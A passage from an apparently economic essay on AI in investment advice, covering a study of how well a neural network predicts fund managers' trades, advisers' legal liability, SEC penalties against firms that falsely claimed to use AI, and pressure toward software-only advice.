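The AI-assisted article has half the influence in every row. In the second row it replaces nothing, so the writer loses no revenue by using AI. This is consistent with the wider coverage of small companies on Seeking Alpha. In the third row it replaces a better article because it is cheaper, and readers may be worse off.

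Many households are in the same position as the neglected companies. Hines (2026) reports in *Shrinking advice sector pushes investors to AI* that high fees and the departure of advisers are pushing Australians without an adviser towards AI trading tools. In Britain, Morgan (2026) asks in *The real test of AI?* who will get access to advice as AI changes the cost of delivering it. Mediocre advice from a machine might still help such people, but a machine that encourages frequent trading could leave them worse off than having no advice.

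### Fund managers whose trades a model can predict

Software that cheaply reproduces a fund manager's decisions should lower the fee the manager can charge. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tested how well a neural network could predict those decisions, using the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2023. For each share in a fund, the network predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or hold over the next quarter. A change of less than 1% in the number of shares counted as holding. The inputs included the fund's past trades, returns and flows, each company's size and valuation, similar funds' trading and the state of the economy. The researchers trained the network on five years of data, tested it on the next two, then moved the window forward a quarter and repeated the process.

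The network predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 52% for a rule that always guessed the manager's most common past action. Managers were easier to predict when they had been in the job longer or ran more funds, and harder when they had more of their own money in the fund.

The holdings on which the network guessed wrong returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for those it guessed correctly. Similarly, the fifth of funds that were hardest to predict beat their peers by 0.36% over the next four quarters, while the easiest fifth lagged by 0.42%. The 0.91-point gap between the two groups of holdings is evidence about where managers add value, but an investor could not have earned it by following the network, because nobody could have sorted a fund's holdings this way before the manager traded.

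Lauren Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that fees were "very hard to justify" for the predictable part. The average management fee in the sample was 0.78%. If investors paid nothing for the predictable 71% of holdings, the whole fee would fall on the other 29%. It would equal about 2.7% of those holdings' value a year, three times the extra return they earned. This estimate assumes all holdings are the same size. The network did worse on managers' largest positions, so the true figure is probably lower.

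Whether the unpredictable holdings justify even the ordinary fee depends on the risk model. Their alpha was 1.90% a year with three factors but only 0.62% with five, which is less than the fee. The predictable holdings had a five-factor alpha of −0.46%. Investors have no reason to pay for a machine to copy those trades either, since an index fund would be simpler and probably cheaper. The finding therefore gives investors more reason to seek lower fees from active managers than to replace those managers with AI.

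In the researchers' model of the industry, investors used to see only how much a manager traded, so a mediocre manager could look busy by making routine trades. Once software can identify the routine trades, investors can pay only for the others. Fees have barely begun to reflect this, as a management fee one percentage point higher was associated with prediction accuracy only about 0.8 points lower.

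Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, points out that the network predicts the direction of a trade but not its size or timing, which a replacement for the manager would also have to decide. Reuter also doubts that unpredictable trades necessarily reflect effort or skill, because investors' deposits and withdrawals, which force a manager to trade, could also affect predictability. ChatGPT, which Reuter asked for a second critique, questioned how much of the accuracy came from managers not trading. The 52% benchmark partly addresses this concern because it already includes the accuracy gained by guessing "hold" when a manager usually holds. A further limit is that the network needed the managers' own trades to learn to imitate them.

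### Who answers for a mistake

Investment advisers in the United States have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, even when they use software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied this duty without waiting for special AI rules. Its director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

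A firm can't easily pass the risk to its clients by contract. When the SEC (2024) penalised Global Predictions, an adviser that advertised AI-driven forecasts, one of the violations was a "hedge clause" that impermissibly tried to limit the adviser's liability. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes another settlement over such clauses. Individuals can be liable too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme* explains that the SEC charged a board member of Rimar Capital, which falsely claimed to trade with AI, on the basis that he "should have known" about the misstatements.

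Liability adds a term to the provider's rule. Automation pays if

Cₕ − Cₘ > d × R + L

where L is the extra yearly cost of errors for which the firm must answer. Software may make fewer errors than people and still have a high L, because one fault can affect every client on the same day. A human adviser's mistake usually affects a few.

Wealthfront manages clients' portfolios without human advisers and is still legally responsible for them. The law requires someone to answer for the result, and a firm can meet that requirement with supervisors who check the software. Clients may want more, especially after losses, when they are most likely to want an explanation. In the Vanguard study, clients with better advisers were less likely to leave after losses. A firm that drops its advisers saves their cost every year but may lose clients when the market falls, so an estimate made during a long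 rise in share prices will overstate the gain from automation.

### Penalties for false AI claims

Some firms have risked penalties to claim that they use AI. The SEC fined Delphia, a Toronto-based adviser, $225,000 for claiming from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and machine learning on clients' data when it lacked those capabilities. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) traces both cases to the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act and the SEC's Marketing Rule, so the firms were penalised for making false statements, regardless of the technology involved.

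Rimar's owner and the board member raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors. They agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties, and the owner also agreed to give up $213,611 in gains and interest and accept an industry ban, with the right to reapply after five years (SEC 2024). The payments come to about 13 cents for each dollar raised. Delphia's penalty equals one year of fees at 0.25% on $90 million. Amounts like these may not deter a firm that thinks it is unlikely to be caught, and WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell to 348 in the 2026 fiscal year.

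These cases suggest that the firms did not expect clients to discount machine analysis, since they would otherwise not have advertised it. Maurya Keating, an SEC examinations official, said in *SEC intensifies scrutiny on ‘AI washing’* that advertising AI lets a firm tell investors it is "cutting-edge", and Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames competitive pressure for the exaggeration. But the firms may have misjudged their clients, since Chen and colleagues found no evidence that hedge funds attracted extra money by disclosing AI. Rimar also lied about its returns and the assets it managed, so investors may have been responding to those claims.

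A more recent case suggests that the AI label may not be enough by itself to attract investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SEC alleges a fake trading platform took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors with AI signals that never existed. Its organisers allegedly impersonated real advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities. If so, they expected people to invest more readily when a known human institution seemed to back the machine.

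### How strong the pressure is

For markets to push investors towards delegation, only some clients have to accept software. If most people insist on a human adviser but a fifth do not, one firm can serve that fifth at 0.25% and grow. Its rivals then have to justify charging four times as much. Fatchett (2026), in *AI and compliance*, a British lawyer's column, asks what clients are paying for if AI does more of the work. The demand may come from clients who have never had an adviser and so have none to give up. The argument gets stronger every year as software improves. Randall (2026), in *AI's uncomfortable question for advisors*, reports a McKinsey executive's view that AI could give sophisticated guidance to the mass affluent, people with substantial savings who are not rich enough for a private bank. The Business Times' *The ‘mass affluent’ are losing their allure for wealth managers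 navigating AI* (2026) describes what this group can now get from AI as "something close to private-banking quality".

The argument against removing the human adviser is that most of the saving comes from moving the portfolio work to software, and a hybrid client already has that saving. Removing the adviser saves the client only another 0.05% to 0.10% a year, while the firm runs a higher risk of clients leaving and loses someone who might catch an error. Krueger (2026), in *If AI Is Doing More of the Work*, argues from the client's side that people pay an adviser for human judgment and personal care. Software-only firms also have to pay to find customers. Sacra estimates that start-ups spend around $650 per new account, about three times what Wealthfront's financial accounts imply. At $650, a client with $100,000 takes 2.6 years to cover that cost in advisory fees, and one with $20,000 takes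 13 years.

Vanguard's hybrid clients paid for a human adviser but delegated the financial judgment to a machine. The second argument is stronger on whether firms will keep human advisers, and the first on who will make the investment decisions.
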